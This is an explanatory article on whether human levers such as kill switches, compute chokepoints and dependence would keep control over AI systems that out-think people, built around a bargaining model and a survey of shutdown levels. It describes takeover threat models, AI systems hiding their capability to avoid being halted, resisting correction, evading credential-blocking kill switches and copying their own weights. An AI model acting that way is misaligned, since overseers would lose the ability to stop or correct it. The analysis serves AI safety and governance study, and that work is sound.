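# Which human levers of power could survive once machines out-think us

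## Why being out-thought might mean losing control

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already match or beat people at many tasks that used to need a human mind, and several companies intend to build systems that would do so at nearly all of them. If they succeed, these systems will have *cognitive superiority* over people, meaning they will be better at reasoning, planning, persuading and inventing. Cognitive superiority is different from *strategic advantage*, which is the ability to get one's way in a conflict of interest, whatever its source. For example, a chess champion in a prison cell may be far cleverer than the guard, but the guard has the strategic advantage because the guard holds the key.

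People who study AI risk disagree about how much strategic advantage machines would gain from their intelligence. Much depends on what people would still control. Today people run the power stations and chip factories, do nearly all the physical work, and make and enforce the law. Each of these is a candidate *lever*, meaning something people control that machines need, or that people can use to hurt or stop machines.

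### The gorilla argument

The usual case for expecting human control to end starts from other animals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls it the "Gorilla Problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued along the same lines. It runs like this:

1. Humans largely decide what happens to gorillas, and gorillas have no say in what happens to humans.
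2. Humans hold that position because of what their minds can do. Strength has little to do with it, since a gorilla is much stronger than a person.
3. People may build machines that surpass them in the same mental abilities.
4. Those machines would then stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas, and the fate of humanity would depend on what the machines did.

Humans could lose control to machines that don't hate them. Few people wish gorillas harm, but gorillas are endangered because people wanted their forests for other things.

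Physics gives some support to the idea that machines could surpass human thought. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison of neurons with processors. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These comparisons don't show that anyone knows how to turn speed and size into good judgement, but they make it hard to believe that the human brain is at the upper limit of intelligence.

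Some critics, including the technology writer Kevin Kelly, object that "smarter than a human" has no clear meaning, because intelligence has many dimensions and no creature need lead on all of them. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post on *Human Compatible*, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees. That does not help the chimpanzees, because a lead on the abilities that decide conflicts is enough to prevail.

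The worry that we might lose control of machines that out-think us is as old as the modern computer, and so is the idea that some lever of power might survive. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC Radio lecture, Turing (1951) considered machines that might out-think people and suggested that we could perhaps keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, we would feel humbled as a species. He mentioned turning off the power only in passing, and did not ask whether a machine that out-thought its operators would let them do it.

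His suggestion is an early version of what people now call a *kill switch*, which is any arrangement for stopping an AI system quickly, from closing an account to cutting a site's power. Some researchers have since become more sceptical of such arrangements. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) says it is generally agreed that shut-off mechanisms, and other ways of limiting what a superintelligent system can do, are "at best temporary safety measures". He cites a source for that agreement but does not test any particular mechanism, so his statement is better read as a report of opinion than as a finding.

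### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, though he calls the animal argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". His neatest objection is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so even a large gap in intelligence does not produce control by itself.

For most of their existence, humans had no more control over chimpanzees than chimpanzees had over them. The tools that changed this accumulated within the last several thousand years, far too quickly for a change in inborn intelligence to be the main cause. Humans gained control because they became numerous and each generation inherited what earlier ones had worked out. Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Gorillas lost out to farms, guns and governments,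 which no individual human could have invented from scratch.

This weakens the second step of the argument, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Accumulated culture is an advantage only over rivals that cannot use it. Gorillas cannot, but language models learn from an enormous share of what people have written down. Carlsmith adds that artificial agents, too, could form groups and make new technology. They do not automatically inherit culture that is unwritten or private, such as a technician's tacit skill, a firm's records, or the trust between people who have worked together for years, nor do they inherit the farms and the guns. People hold these things for now, and if the human position rests on them more than on raw intelligence, it matters a great deal who holds them.

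Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that people choose how to build AI systems and how much power to give them, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. In particular, people can try to produce *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system cares about what happens to people. He says that whether they can produce enough of it is a further question.

Carlsmith's own version of the argument does not use the comparison with animals. It has six premises about *agents*, AI systems that take actions by themselves over many steps, and each premise is conditional on the ones before. The first is that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build agents that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The second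 is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that it will be much harder to build agents that never seek power in unintended ways than agents that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed agents will seek power in ways that do great damage. The fifth is that this will scale up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all six being true at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. He describes the estimate as subjective and highly unstable.

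Levers are relevant mainly to the fifth premise. An agent may escape its instructions, and even do large-scale damage, without being able to keep what it has taken. *Loss of control* means that human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system, and a lever that still works is one way to regain control.

### What the conquests show

Animals never had levers like the ability to switch off a power station, so writers who expect human levers to fail often turn to human history instead. Francisco Pizarro brought down the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards. He captured the emperor, Atahualpa, exploited a civil war that had already split the ruling elite, and took over a chain of command through which a handful of people could direct millions. Hernán Cortés had beaten the Aztecs a decade earlier, also with a small expedition. In both cases the losing side had the land, the food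 and far more people.

The conquests are very weak evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Incas. They had brought steel, horses and guns that they could not have made on the spot. European diseases had weakened the population they attacked. Much of the fighting strength came from local allies, especially for Cortés, whose campaign depended on subject peoples who wanted to end Aztec rule. An AI system would start with none of these advantages. The argument also suffers from selection bias, since people who argue from conquest tend to choose the expeditions that succeeded.

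Despite these objections, the conquests show that a small party can take control of a large society without first holding most of its resources, provided the society is divided and some of its members expect to gain by helping. The Incas' numbers and territory did not protect them once other people were giving the orders. The British East India Company may be a closer parallel than Pizarro. It began as a chartered trading firm and acquired an army, the right to collect taxes and finally the government of much of India through battles, alliances and subsidies. Many of these steps were bargains that some local ruler had reason to accept at the time.

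### Whether intelligence is power

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject the framing behind all these comparisons. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, focuses instead on power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better technology, and AI is more of that technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see the relevant contest as one between an AI system and people who have AI systems of their own, and they see no useful sense in which the machine alone would be the more intelligent side.

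Narayanan and Kapoor describe a route to disaster with two steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to loss of control. Alignment research tries to prevent the second step by making powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first. They accept that capability will probably keep rising, and propose to stop it from bringing more power by using methods engineers already use, such as giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it while it runs, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold. In a later post, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

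The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the same case about physical resources. He asks how an AI system with a trillion dollars and the labour of a million virtual workers would build an army. Large factories would need permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were making, and some would tell the authorities. Building on a deserted island would avoid complaints from neighbours, but the island would have no port or airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries.

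The standard answer is that more intelligent systems can acquire more resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines the claim that superhuman systems might destroy humanity quickly with some new technology, or gradually gain control of the future because power and resources would flow to them more readily than to people. The gradual route needs no exotic technology. A person can already earn money at a remote job and use it to hire workers in a city they never visit, and an AI system with a bank account could do the same.

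An AI may not have to build anything in secret, because firms and armies install AI for its usefulness. Each installation gives it a little of the power that Lee's imaginary conqueror had to build from nothing. Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of weapons and key infrastructure, and concludes that they should not do it. The remaining disagreement is over whether people who compete with one another will refrain from handing over control when holding back puts them at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, but their analysis leaves out military AI, where the pressure to hand over control could be strongest. People could defend themselves with AI tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor envisage, only if those tools were trustworthy. The two acknowledge that in chess the human partner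 can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest, because they think such people already do both nearly as well as chance allows. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution to have brought people to that limit. They answered that he had mistaken a claim about people with tools and training for a claim about brains.

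*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. Current systems are uneven, but they are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks an AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled human. Its figure was about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025 (a later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth), and at least sixteen hours for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026. METR considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring beyond sixteen hours. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its own AI research and development work in August, under human supervision,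 up from less than 1 per cent in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings. On persuasion, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This casts doubt on the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, but it does not refute the prediction, which concerned acts against self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily.

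### Three futures a lever might have to face

People would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that assuming otherwise confuses two meanings of "power". *Power-to* is the capacity to do things, and one party can gain it without taking it from another, as when a researcher who cures cancer gets richer while making everyone else healthier. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. The common argument that capable systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal is about power-to. To conclude that humans would be defeated, one must also explain why the machines would use their power against people or without regard to them. There is more than one possible explanation, and a lever of human power that would work under one may be useless under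 another.

In one possible future the machines are hostile, though not necessarily out of malice. According to Bales, a system pursuing its own goal might want power over people to use their labour and to stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. It would then be working to remove any lever people had over it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup. A hostile system might behave well for years while it arranged a second power supply in case people cut off the first.

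Machines might instead be indifferent, pursuing their goals without giving human welfare any weight. Bales points out that hostility depends on a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. AI systems below this range could not gain power over people. Systems far above it would have little use for human workers and little to fear from human anger, so they might leave people alone. He is unsure whether the zone exists, and he does not consider systems above it safe, since they could change the world drastically and would have one less reason to spare people. An indifferent system could endanger people the way people endanger gorillas, by taking land or electricity for other uses. But because it is not hostile to people, it may go along with their demands as long as that is easier than fighting them.

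Most people could also lose control if the machines do exactly what a few people tell them. Bales mentions that a group could use AI to seize power from everyone else, but sets this aside as a separate problem. It has to be considered when judging levers of power, because the wrong people may already hold them. A government that can switch off any data centre in its territory is well protected against machines that disobey it. But that switch doesn't protect citizens from the government itself, which might no longer need to keep soldiers and officials loyal if machines can do their work. Measures that concentrate control over AI to guard against hostile machines can make it easier for a few people to seize power.

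### Terms for judging a lever

*Leverage* is the bargaining strength that a lever gives its holder, and it has two possible sources. One is *dependence*, which is how much of what AI systems produce would be lost if people stopped cooperating. If technicians walked out of a data centre and the machines kept running for a decade, dependence on those technicians would be low. The other is *imposed cost*, which is the damage people could do to AI systems' aims if cooperation broke down, for instance by bombing the data centre. People could have a lot of one and very little of the other.

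A *chokepoint* is an input with no other supplier, so whoever controls it can withhold it. The most discussed examples concern *compute*, the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI systems. Compute matters partly because the other main input, a trained model's *weights*, is easy to move. The weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Seizing one machine therefore does little if the weights are also stored elsewhere.

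People can also come to depend on AI systems. A hospital that can no longer schedule its operations without an AI system will hesitate to switch that system off, however good its kill switch is. A *fallback* is a way to keep an essential service going without the AI system that normally runs it. Without one, the people who control the switch may decide not to use it because the service would stop.

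## How to test whether a lever would hold

A lever gives people power over machines only if the machines would lose a lot when people pull it, compared with what they could gain by ignoring people altogether. Mohseni (2026) turns that comparison into a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. *Mutualism* is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, such as that of bees and flowers. Many people hope that humans and AI will each need what the other supplies, so that the relationship stays good for both whatever the machines care about. The preprint sets out what would have to be true for that to last.

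### The parts of the model

In this model, humanity and the whole population of AI systems divide one unit of resources, which stands for land, energy, materials and so on. Humanity gets a share x and the AI systems get the rest, 1 − x. The model applies as long as each side's actions affect the other and the split depends on what each side would have if cooperation stopped, even if the two never formally negotiate.

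Five quantities matter most:

- κ (kappa) is AI capability, meaning how much the AI produces towards its own goals from each unit of resources.
- θ (theta) is AI independence, the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep if people stopped contributing. At θ = 0 it can do nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing without them. Dependence is therefore 1 − θ.
- x̄ ("x-bar") is the share of resources that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure working. If people get less than this, they can no longer contribute and the AI's productivity drops to the fraction θ.
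- x_h is the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- γ (gamma) is imposed cost, measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity.

Although people had all the resources before AI, x_h can be less than 1 because AI makes the resources in human hands more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, x_h is 1 divided by the gain in productivity. If each hectare and kilowatt-hour yields five times as much as it used to, people can live as well as before on a fifth of the total, and x_h = 0.2.

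The model also distinguishes what each party would have if the other did not exist from what each would have if bargaining failed. For people, the first is their situation before AI. The second, called the *disagreement point*, can be much worse, because the other side exists and can do harm. Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point. For example, someone who hands a wallet to a robber has accepted the better of two options but is still worse off than if they had never met.

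### When a good deal is possible

Suppose the AI has no alignment at all, so it leaves resources to people only when this pays. If it cooperates and gives people at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). If it takes everything and works alone, it produces κθ. Cooperation is better for it only if κ(1 − x) is more than κθ, which simplifies to x < 1 − θ. In other words, the AI will give people at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. People, for their part, are better off than before AI only if x is more than x_h. A share that satisfies both sides, and keeps people able to contribute, exists only if

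θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h),

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. Capability has dropped out, because κ multiplies both what the AI gets from cooperating and what it gets alone. So a more capable AI does not rule out a good deal just by being more capable. A more independent one may.

Threats add a second source of leverage. If cooperation breaks down and people do damage worth γκ, the AI ends up with κθ − γκ instead of κθ. It will then accept larger human shares, up to 1 − θ + γ, and people can be better off than before only if

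x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The right-hand side is dependence plus imposed cost, so people who are short of one can make up for it with the other. (To be sure that such a deal exists, x̄ has to be below the same limit.)

In the table's example, people need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before (x_h = 0.2) and a twentieth to keep working (x̄ = 0.05).

| AI independence (θ) | Imposed cost (γ) | Most the AI would concede (1 − θ + γ) | Is this more than 0.2? |
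|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Yes |

At θ = 0.7, trade alone is enough to sustain the deal. At θ = 0.95, the deal holds only if people can threaten to destroy more than 15 per cent of the AI's potential output.

Now suppose that in the last row the AI could produce 100 units and people could destroy 20 of them. If the AI's capability doubles, it could produce 200, but people could still destroy only 20. γ then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the most the AI would concede falls to 0.15, and the deal fails. People can do as much damage as before, but it matters less to the AI.

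A deal that rests on threats is also weak because the AI would be better off without people. In the last row, it keeps 75 to 80 units of output but would have 95 if people did not exist. Mohseni therefore does not count such a deal as mutualism. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them productive until it can replace them, but one that only fears them would gain by disarming them straight away.

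### Why people might get less than they could

Even if the inequalities show that a good deal exists, people might not get it. Within the range that both sides would accept, the outcome depends on bargaining power, which in the model covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make firm commitments. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people get either their disagreement point or the bare share x̄ that keeps them working, whichever is better for them. By the preprint's formula, a share of 0.05 in the example above would leave people with about 35 per cent of the welfare they had before AI. This could happen even if the AI depended on people completely, just as an employer can depend on workers and still pay them only enough to turn up.

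To see how often this matters, Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. People could have got a good deal without alignment in 62 per cent of them, but they got one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges of values chosen, so they are not probabilities. In a separate illustration, independence and bargaining power rose together over time. People fell below their old position when θ reached about 0.34, although a deal that would have kept them above it remained possible until θ reached 0.67.

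Competition between people weakens their leverage. Suppose AI systems need a certain ore, and any of three countries could supply all of it. If one country asks for a high price, another can undercut it and still come out ahead. The undercutting stops only when the winner gets no more than it would have had with no deal. This is true even if the AI systems could not run for a day without the ore, because they don't need any particular seller. Dependence gives people leverage only if there is a single supplier or the suppliers act together.

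Competition between AI systems helps people, but only up to a limit. Rival systems that want human partners would bid up the human share until it reached 1 − θ, where the winner would gain nothing from winning. When θ is 0.95, that limit is a twentieth of the resources, however many systems bid.

Even a real chokepoint protects only those who control it. In one calculation, an elite making up 5 per cent of the population controlled what the AI needed. The elite stayed better off than before AI until θ passed 0.92, even if the AI cared about no one. Everyone else already needed a strongly aligned AI to stay better off when θ was 0.5. Mohseni notes that this gap comes from assuming that the rest had less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. With the elite's advantages, they too would have needed no alignment when θ was 0.5.

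### Why today's terms might not last

Suppose people have a good deal with AI and can preserve it by halting further development. If they don't halt, the AI will be stronger and more independent in a few years, and the two sides will have to bargain again. The AI may promise to keep today's terms, but nobody will be able to enforce that promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem* and use it to explain why a declining state sometimes attacks a rising one that would rather have peace. Similarly, people might halt AI development even when both sides would have done better by continuing.

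Partial alignment doesn't necessarily help. In a two-period example, Mohseni scored alignment from 0 (the AI cares only about its own goal) to 1 (it cares only about people). People halted development wastefully in 65 per cent of the possible second periods when alignment was 0, and in 86 per cent when it was 0.8. The share rose because a partly aligned AI had given people a better first deal, so they had more to lose. The wasteful halts disappeared only once alignment passed about 0.995. A binding commitment would also prevent them, but it would have to bind a party that might later out-think whoever enforced it.

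People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI does better by appearing weaker, as long as it expects to gain more from continuing to run than it loses by hiding its ability. An aligned AI has the same incentive, since it also values continuing to run. In the model, all highly capable systems hide their ability as long as they are not too common, so people learn nothing about capability from tests when they most need to know it.

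### If leverage runs out

When the AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear, people stay above their old position only if the AI cares about them. How much it must care depends on what it gives up by leaving them their share. With x_h at 0.2, the preprint's formula gives a minimum alignment of about 0.76 when κ is 10 and about 0.997 when κ is 1,000. The exact values depend on the units used to measure human and AI payoffs, but in any units the requirement approaches perfect alignment if the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with what people gain from them.

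Mohseni argues that levers still matter after people have built aligned systems, because developers and users copy, modify and retire AI systems, and a version that keeps resources for itself may spread faster than one that gives some away. If aligned versions leave people a fifth of the resources, misaligned versions will spread unless penalties take at least a fifth of theirs on average. Monitors who catch half of the misaligned versions would therefore have to take 40 per cent of the resources of each one they catch. The calculation assumes that keeping more resources makes a version spread faster, which may not be true if people choose which versions to keep.

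### What the model assumes

Mohseni assumes that people's leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable, and proves what follows. This assumption is the most important one in the argument, and it has several parts: as capability grows, the AI becomes more independent, the damage people could do becomes small compared with what the AI produces, the AI gains bargaining power, and people lose more from conflict.

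Each part is plausible, but none is certain. Machines would be fully independent if AI could do all the work people do and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, as they have in the past, in which case θ need not reach 1. People may also be able to do more damage if they have AI tools of their own, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Whether γ falls as capability rises has to be checked separately for each lever, because it depends largely on whether the lever does a fixed amount of damage or stops a fixed fraction of output. A bomb that destroys one building full of machines does less relative harm as the number of buildings grows. Cutting the power to every building would stop all the machines however productive they had become, so γ would not fall just because capability rose, but it would fall if the machines got their own power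 supply.

The model also sets a high standard, which is that people must be at least as well off as they were before AI. A lever could fail that test and still keep them alive. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers survival alone and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He imagines a misaligned AI so strong that people can neither punish nor escape it. If it takes everything people make, they have no reason to make much next year, so a patient AI would tax them instead, as a sensible dictator does. For example, if it could take either 10 units this year and 2 in every later year, or 6 every year, it would choose 6 every year as long as it valued next year's output at least half as much as this year's.

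Thompson's result is compatible with Mohseni's. Thompson's AI spares people because it wants what they will produce. He explains that even an AI that was better at everything might leave simpler work to people and save its computing power for harder problems. This protection would disappear if machines could use the same resources better without people, because there would then be nothing worth taxing.

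### Objections

Thompson's explanation relies on *comparative advantage*, which is also the usual reason for thinking people will always have something to sell. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others by spending time on it, even if the others are better at it. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies this to a world where AI beats people at everything. In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so it makes sense to let the human see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

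Mohseni replies that comparative advantage proves only that people add something (θ is less than 1). To stay as well off as before, they need to add more than the share they live on. In Smith's example, the doctor adds $200 to the $2,000 of engineering, or about 9 per cent of the total. If that were the whole economy and people needed a fifth of the resources, her work would not cover her needs. She would also have to be hard to replace, or another doctor would undercut her.

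Smith says his argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. A shortage of computing power would do this, since people don't run on chips, but a shortage of energy or land would affect people too. If AI owners could turn ever more energy into ever more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived, because the city land and human care they needed had become more valuable in other uses. When Smith republished the essay two years later, he described the repost as a case for some kind of limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land that people need. That limit would itself be a lever, and people would have to be able to enforce it.

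A large gap in ability does not prevent trade if the two sides can communicate, as AI systems and people can. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* points out that the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. If we could tell them that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey, both sides would gain. But even though people can make offers to AI systems, they may not have anything valuable to offer.

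Another objection is that a very rich world could keep people comfortable for very little money. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people cheap to keep, but says that this gives an indifferent AI no reason to keep them. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The fraction of the Sun's light that the Earth blocks is about the same as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Yudkowsky argues that a civilisation capturing all the Sun's other light would not spare the Earth just because it could easily do without the rest, as Arnault would not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

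The objection is stronger against the claim that the AI would need to be almost perfectly aligned. If the resources people hold became more productive as fast as AI capability rose, x_h would shrink and the alignment needed would level off. When productivity and capability are equal, the preprint's formula for an AI with full bargaining power puts the alignment needed at about 0.73, however capable the AI becomes. An AI that cared somewhat about people would then be enough. Mohseni doubts that productivity can keep up indefinitely, because people need some physical minimum of land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can absorb any amount.

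Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that if machines no longer needed people, people would be easier to harm but machines would have less reason to harm them. His post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts. In a comment under it, he compares people who had lost their influence to hunter-gatherers today. A modern state could easily wipe out a hunter-gatherer tribe, but the tribe almost never stands in anyone's way. Barnett accepts that people destroy wild animals without meaning to, by clearing forests, but he expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate and form agreements, and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt norms that protect weaker agents, because each of them could one day be the weaker one.

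Mohseni partly agrees. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, people keep their old position when bargaining fails. They become worse off only if the AI wants something they use, which can happen without war or hostility if the AI outbids them for land and energy. So Barnett's argument is strongest for machines with limited goals and weakest for machines that always want more. Even limited goals are a problem if people value being able to correct the AI as well as their standard of living, because an AI with any goal of its own has some reason to resist correction. The better the correction works, the more the AI must care about people in order to accept it.

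A critic in the same discussion argued that machines could extort money from people, on worsening terms as the machines had less to lose from war and people had less to offer. Barnett replied that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the economy so much bigger, but he said he had not fully defended this claim. In Mohseni's model, the critic is right if the AI wants what people have and both its dependence on people and the cost they can impose on it fall to zero. Whether dependence and imposed cost fall that far depends on the levers.

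### Five questions for any lever

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a lever:

1. Do machines need it or fear it?
2. Can they get it elsewhere?
3. Can people use it without the machines' help?
4. Can it be used in time?
5. Would its holders be willing to use it?

The questions about need or fear and about other sources come from Mohseni's model, where they correspond to dependence, imposed cost and the chokepoint result. This reference adds the other three, which are needed because γ in the model is simply what the AI loses when bargaining fails. In practice, somebody has to cause that loss, and they may be unable or unwilling to.

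Need and fear are matters of degree, so one has to compare how much output the machines would lose with what people want from them. Besides turning to rival suppliers, machines might stockpile an input, find a substitute or learn to make it themselves, so a lever may pass this test today and fail it in ten years.

People depend on AI to operate some of their own levers. If AI systems run a power grid's control software, an engineer who orders a shutdown through that software relies on them to carry it out. People may also depend on AI to know when to use a lever. Officials who learn about AI misbehaviour only from reports that other AI systems write may never find out that they have a reason to act. A lever is safer if people can use it by hand, based on information they can check themselves.

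Time matters because the machines can prepare while people notice a problem, agree on what to do and wait for the action to take effect. If stopping the supply of new chips takes three years to hurt an AI system, the system has three years to find another supplier or to do harm with the chips it has. Systems that hide their abilities delay the moment when people notice a problem, and the commitment problem means that waiting usually weakens people's position. But a lever that people can use very quickly is easier to use by mistake.

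Thompson's simplest model shows how a lever can fail because people are unwilling to use it. An AI decides whether to buy zinc from people or steal it, and if it steals, people decide whether to punish it. Punishment would make theft a bad choice for the AI, but people also lose something by punishing, so they will do it only if they would lose more by putting up with the theft. If they would lose 30 by punishing the AI and 20 from the theft, they will put up with the theft. The AI can work this out in advance, so the threat doesn't deter it from stealing, even though people have the power to carry it out. An AI that took 20 at a time could take a great deal in total without any single theft being worth punishing.

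As people come to rely on AI, they lose more by using a lever, so their willingness to use it depends partly on whether they have fallbacks. It also depends on who would lose. A company that earns billions from an AI system may refuse to switch it off even when everyone else would be safer, and a government that uses AI to stay in power may refuse too. People who control a lever can also use it against other people, so a holder who is very willing to act is not always reassuring.

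A lever can pass the first question through either need or fear, but it fails if it is unusable, too slow or held by people unwilling to use it. Several weak levers may work together, since the model adds dependence to the harm humans can impose. But their effects add up only if they threaten different things. Cutting off a data centre's electricity and seizing its chips would each stop the same machines, so having both options does not double the damage. Having both helps mainly because machines that get around one may still be vulnerable to the other.

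## Shutting systems down

When Turing suggested turning off the power, a computer was one machine in one room. A large AI model today may serve millions of people from thousands of chips at several sites, and those sites may also hold hospital records and payrolls. Anyone who wants to stop such a system must decide what to switch off and then find whoever can do it.

### What there is to switch off

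Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ask what the equivalent would be for AI. They describe several levels at which someone could intervene, from the hardware to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. The owner of each level controls its switch, and may not be the company that developed the AI.

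| Level | Who can act | Narrow action | Broad action | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The service provider or the customer's administrator | End one session | Suspend a whole company's account | The customer's other staff |
| Model | The developer, or anyone else who runs a copy | Withdraw one version | Withdraw a whole family of models | Everyone who uses the model |
| Chip | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disable every chip of one type | Anyone whose work shares those chips |
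| Data centre | The operator or its electricity supplier | Shut down one group of machines | Shut down the site | The site's other customers |
| Network | Internet providers and other network operators | Block one address | Cut off many networks | Everyone who communicates through them |

Companies already sell kill switches that work at the account level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But blocking credentials can only stop an agent that has no other credentials, and agents sometimes find ones that people have left exposed.

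A developer can shut down a misbehaving model for everyone, but this also takes it away from customers who have done nothing wrong. If a cloud company runs its own copy, that company has to shut it down as well.

Operators can already disconnect individual chips, but losing one rarely matters because large models run on many chips and operators generally design their services to survive the loss of a few. Some researchers therefore want switches built into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among the controls that authorities could apply at data centres.

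Shutting down a data centre stops everything in it, but it may not stop the AI for long, because operators keep backups so that work can survive an outage. Cutting the network connection leaves the machines running but prevents a system from reaching anything outside, which contains the harm and gives people time to find the machines.

Acting at a deeper level can be less disruptive. For example, disconnecting one chip disrupts much less than suspending a large company's account. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing the least disruptive action that would end the incident, which depends on what is happening. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can close the account or block the criminal's internet address. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, several owners may have to act together. Somebody then has to find out where the incident started,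 which switch would stop it, who owns that switch and how to reach them, and afterwards check that the switch worked.

### One company's servers and copied weights

A system that runs only on its developer's servers is easy to stop in principle. Users send requests and receive answers but never get the weights, so if the developer stops running the model, nobody else can start it again.

Once someone else has a model's weights, the developer can no longer shut down every copy. The new holder can run the model on other chips, under another name, in a country where the developer's government has no authority. Thieves might take the weights, or an AI system might copy its own. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights for anyone to download, so they could not recall a model even if it turned out to be dangerous.

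To stop a copied model for good, people have to find every copy, because any copy they miss can be copied again. Suppose a model has spread to 50 places, and investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding it in each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 50 copies is only about 8 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance at each place, it would still be only about 60 per cent, and they would not know whether they had finished. It helps that a copy does nothing until someone runs it on suitable hardware, but stopping the copies they miss then depends on whoever controls the chips.

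### How fast people stopped the agents of July 2026

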